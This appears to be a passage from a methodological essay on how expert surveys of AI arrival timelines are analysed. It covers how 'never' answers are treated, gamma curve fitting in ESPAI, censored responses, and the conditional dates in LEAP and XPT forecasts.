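Reporting the "never" answers separately keeps all the information if readers see both numbers. Müller and Bostrom did report them, but their abstract gives only the years, and people quote the years. Organisers can avoid the problem by ranking "never" after every year and also stating how many "never" answers there were.

### Is there a good reason to drop them?

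One reason could be that people misread the question, and Müller and Bostrom's own results offer some evidence of this. Before asking about dates, they asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. About 30 people (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, that means HLMI is all but impossible, so those people should have ticked "never" even for a 10% chance. Only two respondents did, so at least 28 of the 30 must have named a year for a 10% chance or left the question blank. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough.

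This shows that a tick next to a sweeping statement can be unreliable. But nearly all of these people gave dates, and Müller and Bostrom included those dates in the medians. If confusion is a reason to exclude answers, it applies equally to confused people who name a year and those who say "never". Excluding only the people who say "never" makes the resulting dates earlier.

Some people may also have had a different concept of intelligence in mind, as many voters at AI@50 probably did. Someone who thinks that human intelligence requires consciousness, and that no machine could be conscious, will answer "never" to a question the organisers didn't mean to ask. Someone with the same concept who thinks machines could be conscious might answer 2080, and that date would be just as hard to compare with the others. The remedy is a clearer definition, or a follow-up question about why people think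 such a system will or will not exist, like the one in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*.

Others might tick "never" as a protest against the survey. But the people most inclined to protest probably don't respond at all. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI who had spoken at one of the conferences, told the organisers, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom had asked people to reply even if they thought the exercise misguided. They also picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to answer, to see whether sceptics were staying away. Three answered, and Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected HLMI later. This is very weak reassurance, since the other 25 still refused, and one of the three gave a 90% year that was 169 years later than the median for the same conference.

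Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. If so, dropping "never" answers removes doubters from a sample that already has too few.

Experts who rule out a technology can be wrong. Dafoe and Russell recall that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a good reason to be wary of "never" as a forecast, but not to leave it out of a survey. Müller and Bostrom say they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts rather than to obtain well-founded predictions, and that perception includes views that turn out to be wrong.

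Survey organisers could fairly exclude answers that contradict themselves, such as "never" for a 10% chance and a year for a 90% chance, as long as they also exclude people whose dates contradict each other.

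## What can be inferred from an expert who stays below 50% at the last date asked?

An expert who stays below 50% at the last date asked has given a censored answer, so we can't tell when their probability would reach 50%, or whether it ever would. We can infer only that their eventual probability is at least as high as the last one they gave. In the fixed-years form of ESPAI's 2023 round, up to half of those asked about HLMI and more than half of those asked about FAOL were in this position. AI Impacts still assigned each of them a 50% year, because its method draws a complete curve from every set of three answers and all of these curves end at 100%.

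### How three answers become a curve

AI Impacts has good reasons to want complete curves. It can't combine the answers from its two question forms until those answers are in the same format. Adamczewski adds that the HLMI and FAOL questions stop at different dates, and that "in 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each round. Without curves, there would be few dates at which to compare any two sets of answers.

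In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, the curves came from the *gamma distribution*, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. Two numbers, the shape k and the scale θ, define each curve:

F(t) = 1 ÷ (Γ(k) × θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ u^(k−1) × e^(−u/θ) du

Here t is the number of years from the survey, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. When k is a whole number, the formula describes the wait for k breakthroughs that must happen one after another, each taking θ years on average. With k = 1, the chance that the event happens in the next year, if it hasn't happened yet, is always the same. With a larger k, that chance starts near zero and rises, so the curve is flat at first and then steepens. With k below 1, the chance is highest at the start. The scale θ only stretches the curve, so doubling it doubles the number of years to reach any given probability.

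Grace and colleagues chose k and θ for each respondent by *least squares*, which means finding the values that make the sum of the squared errors between the curve and the respondent's three answers as small as possible. A curve that misses by 3, 1 and 2 percentage points scores 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, which is worse than the 12 scored by a curve that misses by 2 points each time. Zhang and colleagues fitted their curves in the same way. The two teams then combined the curves differently, but both used individual curves that extended far beyond the answers.

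### Why every fitted curve ends at 100%

A gamma curve describes how long something takes to happen, assuming that it does happen, so F(t) approaches 100% as t grows, whatever the values of k and θ. Zhang and colleagues know that some of their respondents may not share this assumption. They think the assumption probably helps to explain why their group curve is so steep, and they warn readers to keep it in mind when looking at dates far in the future.

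The doubter from the earlier example, whose probability never rises above 30%, shows how large the error can be. The least-squares gamma curve for his answers of 10%, 20% and 30% looks like a good fit, passing through about 11%, 19% and 30%. It then keeps climbing toward certainty and reaches 50% after about 86 years, around 2112, although he has no 50% year at all. The patient expert gives the same three answers and gets the same curve, but it is only about twelve years off for her because her real 50% year is 2100. Checking the fit can't reveal the doubter's error, because it only compares the curve with the answers at the three dates, where they roughly match.

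If AI Impacts had randomly assigned the doubter the fixed-probabilities form, his fitted curve would have been too low instead of far too high. Suppose he entered 10 years for a 10% chance and typed "never" for 50% and 90%. With "never" recorded as 100 million years, the least-squares gamma curve for those answers reaches only about 13% after a century and 17% after a thousand years, well below his actual 30%. Hardly anyone typed "never" in 2023, so this underestimate is probably much less common than the overestimate from the other form.

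Adamczewski found that most of the individual curves for FAOL were close to certainty by 2500. But nobody who answered the fixed-years form was asked about any date after 2073, so for them the near-certainty comes from the gamma formula. He also calculated that the group forecast for FAOL, made by averaging gamma curves, reaches 80% in 2843. If the respondents' eventual probabilities average less than 80%, a forecast that matched their views would never reach that level.

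### One set of answers, four curves

In 2023, the median answers about FAOL were 0% at 10 years, 2% at 20 years and 10% at 50 years. If one person gave all three answers, what would her 50% year be?

The simplest assumption is a constant yearly chance, which gives F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt). If the curve reaches 10% after 50 years, λ is −ln(0.9) ÷ 50, or about 0.0021, a chance of roughly 0.2% each year. The curve then reaches 50% after ln(2) ÷ λ, or about 329 years.

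That curve is too high at 20 years, where it gives 4% instead of her 2%. A *Weibull curve* can pass through both points, because it lets the yearly chance rise or fall over time:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/s)^k)

The two numbers to find are again a shape k and a scale s. Rearranging the formula gives (t/s)^k = −ln(1 − F), which is 0.0202 at 20 years and 0.1054 at 50 years. Dividing one by the other removes s:

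k = ln(0.1054 ÷ 0.0202) ÷ ln(50 ÷ 20) ≈ 1.80

This makes s about 174 years, and the curve reaches 50% after s × (ln 2)^(1/k), or about 142 years.

A third curve also passes through both points but levels off at 30%. It is 0.3 times a Weibull curve with k ≈ 1.93 and s ≈ 80 years. The table compares these three with the gamma curve that ESPAI's least-squares method would produce.

| Curve | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | Reaches 50% after |
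|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 0% | 2% | 10% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Constant yearly chance | 2.1% | 4.1% | 10% | 19% | 34% | 329 years |
| Gamma, least squares | 0.4% | 1.8% | 10% | 30% | 66% | About 150 years |
| Weibull | 0.6% | 2% | 10% | 31% | 72% | 142 years |
| Weibull levelling off at 30% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 24% | 30% | Never |

The last three curves differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points at the dates she was asked about, less than the rounding in her answers. After 200 years, the two that keep climbing are at 66% and 72%, while the one that levels off is at 30%. Her answers give some reason to reject the constant yearly chance, but none to choose between the other three.

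An analyst could still choose between the curves if there were a good theory of what people's beliefs about AI look like. Adamczewski doesn't know of any strong argument for a particular family of curves, and he says the earlier papers never justified choosing the gamma. The expert's own reasons would be more helpful. A curve that keeps climbing makes sense if she thinks automating every job is a long series of hard but solvable engineering problems, but the curve should level off if she suspects that some jobs will always need a person. ESPAI's question about when these machines will arrive doesn't cover those reasons.

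### Reading a low answer as censored

Medical researchers often work with incomplete dates. In a five-year study of how long patients stay well after an operation, some patients will still be well when the study ends. The researchers record "more than five years" for these patients rather than inventing a relapse date or dropping them, which would make the operation look worse than it is. *Survival analysis*, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, includes methods for using such censored records alongside exact ones.

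An analyst can treat the 50% year the same way. If a respondent gives 30% at 20 years and 70% at 40, her 50% year is between 20 and 40 years away. If she gives 60% at 10 years, it is less than 10 years away. If she is still below 50% at the last date asked, her 50% year is later than that date or doesn't exist. These conclusions require no formula and hold for any consistent respondent who gave those answers.

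An expert whose probability never reaches 50% has no date for the analyst to find, unlike a patient who will eventually relapse. This doesn't affect the median, because the analyst can rank all answers still below 50% at the last date asked after the others, along with "never" answers. If fewer than half of the respondents reach 50% by that date, the analyst can only say that the median comes later or doesn't exist.

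In medical studies, patients sometimes leave early because they are getting worse, which makes the censored records misleading. This is less of a problem in these surveys, because each question stops at the same number of years for everyone who answers it, whatever they believe.

Adamczewski published the raw answers that this reading requires. These are the answers to the fixed-years form in 2023:

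| Milestone and years ahead | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% | 18.3% |
| HLMI, 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% | 34.7% |
| HLMI, 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% | 54.6% |
| FAOL, 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% | 6.0% |
| FAOL, 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% | 12.3% |
| FAOL, 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% | 24.7% |

For HLMI, the median answer reaches 50% at 40 years, the last date asked, so the median 50% year is about 2063. In 2016, the median answer at 40 years was 30%, so one could infer only that the median 50% year was after 2056.

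For FAOL, the median answer is still only 10% at 50 years, so the median 50% year comes after 2073, but we can't tell from these answers how long after. The 85th percentile is 60%, so at least 15% of respondents were above even odds. If more than about 45% had given 50% or more, the mean would have to be higher than the reported 24.7%, even if everyone else had given the lowest answers that the median allows. So between about 55% and 85% of these respondents have a censored 50% year.

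The published group forecast for FAOL in that round is 2116, 43 years after the last date in the fixed-years form. Portfolio gives 2098 for the 2024 round, which is also later than the last date asked, which would have been 2074. These forecasts are only partly extrapolation, because the people who named years did give dates that late. But for the other half of the respondents, the curve at 2116 relies entirely on the gamma formula to extend their answers.

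For some of these experts, even the formula doesn't give a definite year. The 15th percentile for FAOL is 0% at 50 years, so at least 15% of respondents gave a probability of zero, or too close to zero to show in the data. Since a cumulative curve can't fall, they must have given zero for the earlier dates as well. Any gamma curve that stays near zero for half a century fits three zeros almost perfectly, whether it reaches 50% after 500 years or after 50,000. Least squares therefore can't determine the 50% year, which depends on where the software stops searching unless the analyst adds a special rule.

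Reading answers as censored discards the difference between someone who gives 0% at the last date and someone who gives 49%. The analyst can recover some of this information by looking at lower probabilities, which more people's curves reach. The median respondent to the fixed-years form gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2033 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2073. The gap between tasks and occupations at that level is therefore 40 years, and finding it requires no fitted curves.

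Lower probabilities also help when comparing rounds. For HLMI, the median answer was 30% for 2056 in the 2016 round and 30% for 2043 in the 2023 round, which is 13 years earlier. This comparison doesn't require guessing where the 2016 respondents' curves would have reached 50%. Some of the change could be because the 2023 round covered more conferences, although Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new and the original conferences had similar opinions.

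### Can the eventual probability be estimated too?

Medical researchers use another method when some patients will never relapse. After some cancer treatments, relapses are common for a few years and then stop almost completely, because the remaining patients are cured. An ordinary waiting-time curve would predict that everyone eventually relapses. A *cure model* instead estimates both the share of patients who will ever relapse and when those patients will relapse.

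The same formula works for a person's belief about AI:

F(t) = π × G(t)

π is the eventual probability. G(t) is an ordinary curve that climbs to 100%, and it describes when the event happens if it ever does. The curve for the whole belief levels off at π. If π is above 50%, the 50% year comes when G(t) reaches 0.5 ÷ π. For someone with an eventual probability of 80%, that is when G(t) reaches 62.5%.

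In medicine, π is a share of patients, which researchers can estimate by counting relapses, but here it is one expert's degree of belief, and the only evidence for it is the three numbers she entered.

This formula describes the doubter correctly, and the gamma curve becomes the special case in which π is 100%. But a respondent's answers can hardly determine π when they are all well below 50%. The next table again uses the imaginary person with the FAOL medians. For each value of π, a Weibull curve for G(t) can make F(t) pass exactly through 2% at 20 years and 10% at 50 years, so only her answer at 10 years could show which value is right.

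| Eventual probability π | F(t) at 10 years | Reaches 50% after |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.45% | Never |
| 30% | 0.54% | Never |
| 60% | 0.57% | 174 years |
| 100% | 0.58% | 142 years |

Her answer at 10 years was 0%. To distinguish an eventual probability of 15% from one of 100%, she would have had to report her belief to within about a tenth of a percentage point, and hardly anyone has beliefs that precise about the automation of all human work.

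The reason is that the early part of the curve contains almost no information about π. While t is small compared with s, the Weibull curve is approximately (t/s)^k, so:

F(t) ≈ (π ÷ s^k) × t^k

The early part of the curve depends almost entirely on the ratio π ÷ s^k, so doubling both π and s^k barely changes it. An expert who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive, but very slowly, can therefore give nearly the same low percentages for the next few decades as one who thinks it probably won't arrive, but will come fairly soon if it does.

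Medical researchers can tell the two apart if they follow patients long enough to see relapses stop. A survey could do something similar by asking about much later dates, such as 200 and 500 years ahead. Even if a curve slows within the first 50 years, that doesn't prove it has a ceiling. The doubter's and the patient expert's probabilities both rise by one percentage point a year for the first 20 years and by half a point a year for the next 20, but the patient expert's eventually reaches 100%.

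Pooling the answers of several hundred people wouldn't solve this. An analyst who assumed that everyone shares the same G(t) and differs only in π would get a precise estimate of each person's eventual probability, but the precision would come from the assumption. Someone who simply expects slow progress would be recorded as doubting that the event will ever happen.

The answers set a lower limit on π because a cumulative curve can't fall. For the imaginary person, π is between 10% and 100%. The same reasoning applies to averages. Among the people who gave probabilities in 2023, the average eventual probability must be at least 54.6% for HLMI, assuming science isn't disrupted, and at least 24.7% for FAOL. The upper limit is 100% in both cases. These ranges are wide, but calculating them doesn't require choosing a curve.

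Asking experts for the probability that advanced AI ever arrives would help far more than a better formula. If the imaginary person put that probability at 30%, her answers for 20 and 50 years would be enough to determine a Weibull curve for G(t). The analyst would still have to assume the shape of the curve between and beyond those dates, but not the eventual probability.

### Does the choice of curve change the group's forecast?

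Adamczewski tested several alternatives to the gamma curves on the 2023 data, and the group forecast hardly changed, which might suggest that the choice of curve doesn't matter.

He first pointed out that the gamma curves fit some individual answers badly. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. In the worst cases, the least-squares curve matched two of a respondent's answers and missed the third, which was always the one for 10% or 90%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98% for the same date.

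Adamczewski blames the use of squared errors, which treat a gap of ten percentage points the same wherever it occurs. Moving from 90% to 99.98% costs about as much as moving from 45% to 55%, even though the first change turns a serious doubt into almost none. He prefers the *log loss*, which adds up the following for each answer p and fitted value q:

−[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

By this measure, the penalty for moving from 90% to 99.98% is about 26 times the penalty for moving from 45% to 55%. With the log loss, the fitted curves no longer fell far from the 10% or 90% answers. He estimated informally that squared errors had produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data.

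He also tried other families of curves, including the Weibull and the generalised gamma, which has three adjustable numbers. He then tried "flexible" curves of his own design, which always pass through all three answers. Each change had little effect on the group curve. He suggests this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but says he still doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small.

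These results show that the group forecast doesn't depend much on how closely the curves follow the answers people gave. They don't show whether it depends on the eventual probability, because none of the tests varied that. Gamma, Weibull and generalised gamma curves all climb to 100%. Adamczewski describes his flexible curves as probability distributions too, and he doesn't mention letting any of them level off at a lower value. Curves that share an assumption about the distant future can give similar forecasts even if that assumption is wrong. Making a curve pass through all three answers doesn't settle the eventual probability either, since the Weibull curve that reaches 50% after 142 years and the one that levels off at 30% both pass through the same answers at 20 and 50 years.

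Grace et al. and Zhang et al. also drew a LOESS curve, a smoothed line that follows the data points locally without assuming a formula. This avoids the gamma assumption, but it can't recover the eventual probability. Beyond the last date in the fixed-years form, the only data points come from people who were asked to name the years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, so every point is at one of those three values. At distant dates, the curve therefore describes only the people who were willing to name such dates.

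A ceiling would matter more if the published year falls after the last date asked. For HLMI, the 2023 forecast reaches 50% in 2047, well before the last date asked in the fixed-years form. The curves there lie between answers that people gave, so different assumptions about the distant future should hardly change the date. For FAOL, the forecast reaches 50% in 2116, far beyond the last date asked. In the most extreme case, the curves of everyone who gave probabilities would stay flat after 50 years, and their average would remain at 24.7%. If the two question forms had equal numbers of respondents, the whole group would then reach 50% only once the average among the other half passed 75%.

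The true effect is probably between that case and no effect. Adamczewski's code and the survey data are public, so anyone could narrow the range by refitting the low answers with ceilings of 30%, 60% and 100% and comparing the group curves.

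## How should a date given under a condition be read?

No formula can extract an eventual probability from three low answers, but LEAP's organisers ask directly for something close to that probability. Panelists first give the chance that the event happens before 2100, and then name a year. That year is a conditional date, as is every date in ESPAI's HLMI block, but the conditions differ. LEAP panelists answer under an *arrival condition* (the event happens before some date), while ESPAI respondents answer under a *world condition* (nothing seriously disrupts science).

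If a forecast assumes that advanced AI will eventually arrive, a reader can remove that condition by multiplying the forecast probability for a given date by the probability that it ever arrives, provided the survey collected both. Removing a condition about the state of the world takes two more estimates: the probability that the condition holds, and the probability of arrival by that date if it doesn't. ESPAI's HLMI question collects neither estimate.

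### From LEAP's 2050 to an unconditional year

The Forecasting Research Institute ran LEAP's eighth wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median chance was also 80%, and their median year under the same assumption was 2047.

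The institute's announcement put these figures under a heading that mentions a median forecast of AGI by 2050 and omits the condition. The text below the heading includes it, but anyone who reads only the heading will think that experts gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2050.

Suppose a single panelist had given exactly the experts' median answers. Her overall probability for any year t up to 2100 is:

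P(by t) = P(before 2100) × P(by t, given before 2100)

This is the earlier formula for a curve that levels off, F(t) = π × G(t), with arrival before 2100 in place of arrival at any time. One term is enough because if AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, it hasn't arrived by 2050 either.

| Year | Chance by then, if before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
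| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the panelist who names 2050 thinks AGI will probably not have arrived by 2050. Her overall probability reaches 50% when her conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between her conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065, so if the probability rises evenly between those years, her 50% year is 2057 or 2058.

The size of the correction depends on her first answer. The next table keeps her conditional dates and changes only the chance of arrival before 2100.

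| Chance before 2100 | Conditional probability needed | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 90% | 56% | 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 2057 or 2058 |
| 70% | 71% | 2063 |
| 60% | 83% | 2077 |
| 50% | 100% | 2100 |
| 40% | Out of reach | None before 2100 |

All seven of these people would give LEAP the same year, 2050. The person in the last row may have a 50% year in the next century or none at all, and we can't tell which from her answers.

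The rows for 60% and 50% also assume that the last quarter of the conditional probability is spread evenly between 2065 and 2100. If all of it fell before 2080, those two people would reach 50% in 2070 and 2080 instead. LEAP's published figures include no point on the curve between 2065 and 2100 that would help a reader choose between these assumptions.

An imaginary superforecaster whose answers match the group's medians gives a 40% chance by 2047. The calculation can't go further because the announcement doesn't give a 25% or 75% year for the superforecasters.

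Converting a date doesn't make it more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI models have already outpaced most LEAP panelists' near-term benchmark forecasts.

### What goes wrong with group medians

It is tempting to say that LEAP's experts as a group put AGI at 40% by 2050. But the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers, and the person in the middle of one set may be far from the middle of the other. Three invented experts show what can happen:

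| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

The medians of the two answers match LEAP's, and their product is 40%, but the median of the three experts' own overall probabilities is 27%. Most of the difference is due to Expert C, who, like the doubter, thinks that AGI will come soon if it comes at all. If A and C swapped their conditional answers, the overall probabilities would be 90%, 40% and 6%, and their median would be 40%.

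The median overall probability for 2050 depends on whether the experts who doubt arrival tend to name early or late years, which can't be worked out from the two medians. It can't be above 50%, because nobody's overall probability can be higher than their conditional one, but in principle it could be close to zero. To find it, the institute would have to multiply each panelist's two answers together and take the median of the products.

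The years 2039 and 2065 also need care because "a 25% probability by 2039" could mean three different things. In the first three waves, each panelist gave a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile for most numerical questions, and the headline figures are medians across experts, according to the white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). If the institute did the same in Wave 8, then 2039 is the median of the years by which each expert saw a 25% chance, and it describes how unsure a typical expert is.

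But the white paper also has charts of how the experts' central forecasts differ. If the figures describe that spread, a quarter of the experts gave a conditional median of 2039 or earlier, and the range from 2039 to 2065 shows disagreement between experts. The 20% and 60% in the first table would then mean nothing. A third possibility is that the figures come from a pooled distribution, which the white paper uses to combine the uncertainty within each expert's forecast with the disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found that each accounts for about half of the total variation, so ignoring either would be unsafe. The wording of the announcement fits the first reading best, but the institute doesn't explain there how it formed the figures.

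It also doesn't explain whether everyone named a year. A panelist who gives AGI no chance before 2100 can't say when before 2100 it will arrive, and one who gives it a 5% chance can answer only by picturing a world she thinks very unlikely. If such people skipped the second question, the 80% figure describes the whole panel and the 2050 date describes only its more confident members. If they answered, someone who gives AGI a 5% chance had as much influence on the 2050 date as someone who is certain of it. It isn't obvious whether including them would make the date earlier or later. Among the three invented experts, leaving out C lowers the median conditional chance by 2050 from 50% to 35%, because C is the one who expects an early arrival.

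Some results that contain no date also assume that HLMI will arrive. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and then to say how likely it is that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that point. The median answer was 75%. Under the same assumption, respondents gave an average chance of 31% that the long-run impact on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. If the doubter, who gives HLMI a 30% chance of ever existing, agreed with both figures, his overall probabilities would be about 23% for the much more capable machines within 30 years of HLMI and 9% for a bad outcome from HLMI. Quoting the 75% and the 31% without the assumption would overstate his probabilities more than threefold.

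### When the event is a verdict

LEAP's question is about the panel's agreement, which could come before AGI as well as after it, so a careful forecaster has to add up two possibilities:

P(panel agrees) = P(AGI) × P(panel agrees, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(panel agrees, given no AGI)

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal gives an example about rapid AI progress by 2030. A forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress if it happens, and a 20% chance of calling progress rapid if it isn't. She should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

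The same arithmetic can raise an answer from below 50% to above it. With those error rates, a panelist who gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving before 2100 should answer 51.5%, so the survey would count them as expecting AGI this century even though they think it probably won't arrive by then.

The error rates for AGI before 2100 are presumably lower than that, since the panel would have decades to correct a mistake. But few of today's panelists will still be voting in the 2090s, so forecasters have to guess at their successors' standards. A delay in reaching agreement probably affects the dates more than it affects the 80%. If experts expect the majority to accept that AGI has arrived three years after it does, a median of 2050 for the verdict means 2047 for AGI itself.

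LEAP's organisers had already had difficulty with this kind of question in 2025. In the first wave, they asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that a slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matched the general level of AI progress. The experts' average for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

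Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One person may be 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose "slow" and another 99% sure of it, and both will answer 30%. Bouchard compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Either almost all of them will say so or almost none will. It therefore seems that someone who thinks an eruption is 49% likely would have to answer 0%, while someone who thinks it is 51% likely would have to answer 100%.

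The scoring rule partly supports the institute's reading. According to titotal, the institute scores these answers by squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the person who gives an eruption a 49% chance, that average is 0.49 × 100% + 0.51 × 0%, or 49%. Her best forecast of the vote therefore equals her probability of an eruption, even though she is sure the vote won't be anywhere near 49%.

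This works only if the panel will be unanimous and right. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. With that same 23% belief, her best answer is 36% under squared error but would be 20% if the institute scored by absolute error.

Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long questionnaire. The scenarios filled more than three pages, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question. As titotal points out, the report also mixed up the versions, so nobody can be sure which question respondents were answering.

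By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers still defended the design. They said they couldn't score the forecasts without a rule for deciding in 2030 whether progress had been rapid, and they thought it useful to have stubborn people predict what their peers would say. They also said the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted the case for questions that can be scored but wanted a direct question about AI progress as well.

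That would also have helped in Wave 8. Its AGI question does ask for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, so nobody has to convert a share of votes into a probability. But the answer still mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. A panelist may answer 50% because she thinks AGI is 50% likely and trusts her colleagues to recognise it, or because she thinks they are equally likely to agree or disagree whether or not AGI has arrived.

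### Asking for the probabilities directly

The Forecasting Research Institute had avoided arrival conditions in an earlier project. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophes and the developments that might lead to them. One question was how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. The first three columns of figures below give the medians from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post written jointly with the institute. The last two columns are calculated by treating each row as one person's answers and assuming that the probability rises evenly between the dates.

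| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 50% year | Median year, if before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | About 2077 | About 2066 |
| All experts (12–15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | About 2056 | About 2049 |
| AI experts only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% | About 2055 | About 2049 |

The last column is the year the respondents would have given if the organisers had used LEAP's question. That year is eleven years too early for the superforecasters and six or seven years too early for the experts. With direct questions, the reader sees at once that the superforecasters gave well below even odds for 2050, and no one has to name a date for something they doubt will happen.

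Conditional dates can also distort a comparison between the tournament and LEAP, which came four years later. The tournament's experts gave 45.5% by 2050. The LEAP experts' conditional median was 2050, which looks like a small rise to 50%, but multiplying by the 80% probability of the condition gives about 40%, a small fall. Superforecasters' estimates rise either way, from 20.5% by 2050 in the tournament to an apparent 50% by 2047 in LEAP, but the adjusted figure is closer to 40%. These adjusted figures are rough because they are products of medians. The two expert panels also judged different events, and one had at most 15 experts. The comparison therefore doesn't support the conclusion that experts have become more sceptical, or that they have become less so.

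Direct questions don't guarantee consistent answers. After the tournament, the organisers asked for the probability of AGI by 2070, this time defining it as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median was 13% and the experts' was 25%. Both are lower than the tournament forecasts that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050, even though that date is twenty years earlier, so these can't be forecasts of the same thing. Perhaps the forecasters expected Bostrom to recognise AGI well before machines could cheaply replace all workers. The later survey also had more respondents, no team discussion and no rewards for accuracy.

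The same follow-up survey had people rate their agreement with the statement that AGI will arise within the next 50 years (by the end of 2072). About 38% of superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, though only about 26% had given AGI a chance of 50% or more by 2070. Among the experts, the shares were about 61% and 36%. Unless many people's forecasts first reached 50% in 2071 or 2072, at least one in ten superforecasters and nearly a quarter of the experts agreed that AGI "will arise" while putting it below even odds. A survey that records only agreement would not distinguish them from people who gave AGI even odds or better.

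### Conditions about the world

The tournament did not tell its forecasters to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Hadshar lists wars, economic downturns, deliberate slowdowns and catastrophes unrelated to AI among the forecasters' reasons for expecting AGI later. Anyone who took these seriously would have lowered their probabilities.

Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey and to ESPAI's HLMI block had to assume no "major negative disruption". An earlier poll, which Sandberg and Bostrom conducted among 35 people at a conference in 2011, had a narrower condition, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". A depression that halved research budgets for ten years would arguably violate the first condition but not the second. Dates given under similar-looking conditions can therefore exclude different scenarios.

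The reader can't convert such a date with a single multiplication. If AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, it certainly hasn't arrived by 2050, but if a war disrupts science in 2040, HLMI may still exist by 2050. It may have come before the war, or research may have recovered quickly. The formula therefore needs a second term:

P(by t) = P(no disruption by t) × P(by t, given no disruption) + P(disruption by t) × P(by t, given disruption)

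Take a respondent who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, assuming no disruption. That is also the group's forecast from ESPAI's 2023 round. The other figures in this table are invented:

| Year | Chance of disruption by then | HLMI by then, given no disruption | HLMI by then, given disruption | Overall chance of HLMI by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2047 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| 2060 | 28% | 65% | 20% | 52% |

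If a respondent sees a 20% chance of a disruption, and gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 without one and a 10% chance with one, her overall probability for 2047 is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. She is therefore below even odds for the year that the survey records as her 50% year. If her probability rises evenly, she reaches 50% only in about 2057. Every respondent who thinks that a disruption is possible and would make HLMI less likely than not by the recorded date is also below 50% for that date, by a larger or smaller amount.

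If an expert gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 assuming no disruption, how much later her unconditional date is depends on how likely a disruption is and how much it would delay HLMI. If a reader knows only that she puts the risk of disruption by 2047 at 20%, her overall probability of HLMI by then could be anywhere from 40%, if a disruption would rule it out, to 60%, if a disruption would guarantee it.

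The upper half of that range is more plausible than it looks. The tournament's forecasters also argued that wars could speed up AI by starting an arms race. A respondent who expects this has to decide whether such a war counts as a "negative" disruption of science, which the wording leaves unclear. If she thinks AI itself might cause the disruption, the condition would exclude the scenarios in which AI advances fastest, so her conditional date could be later than her unconditional one.

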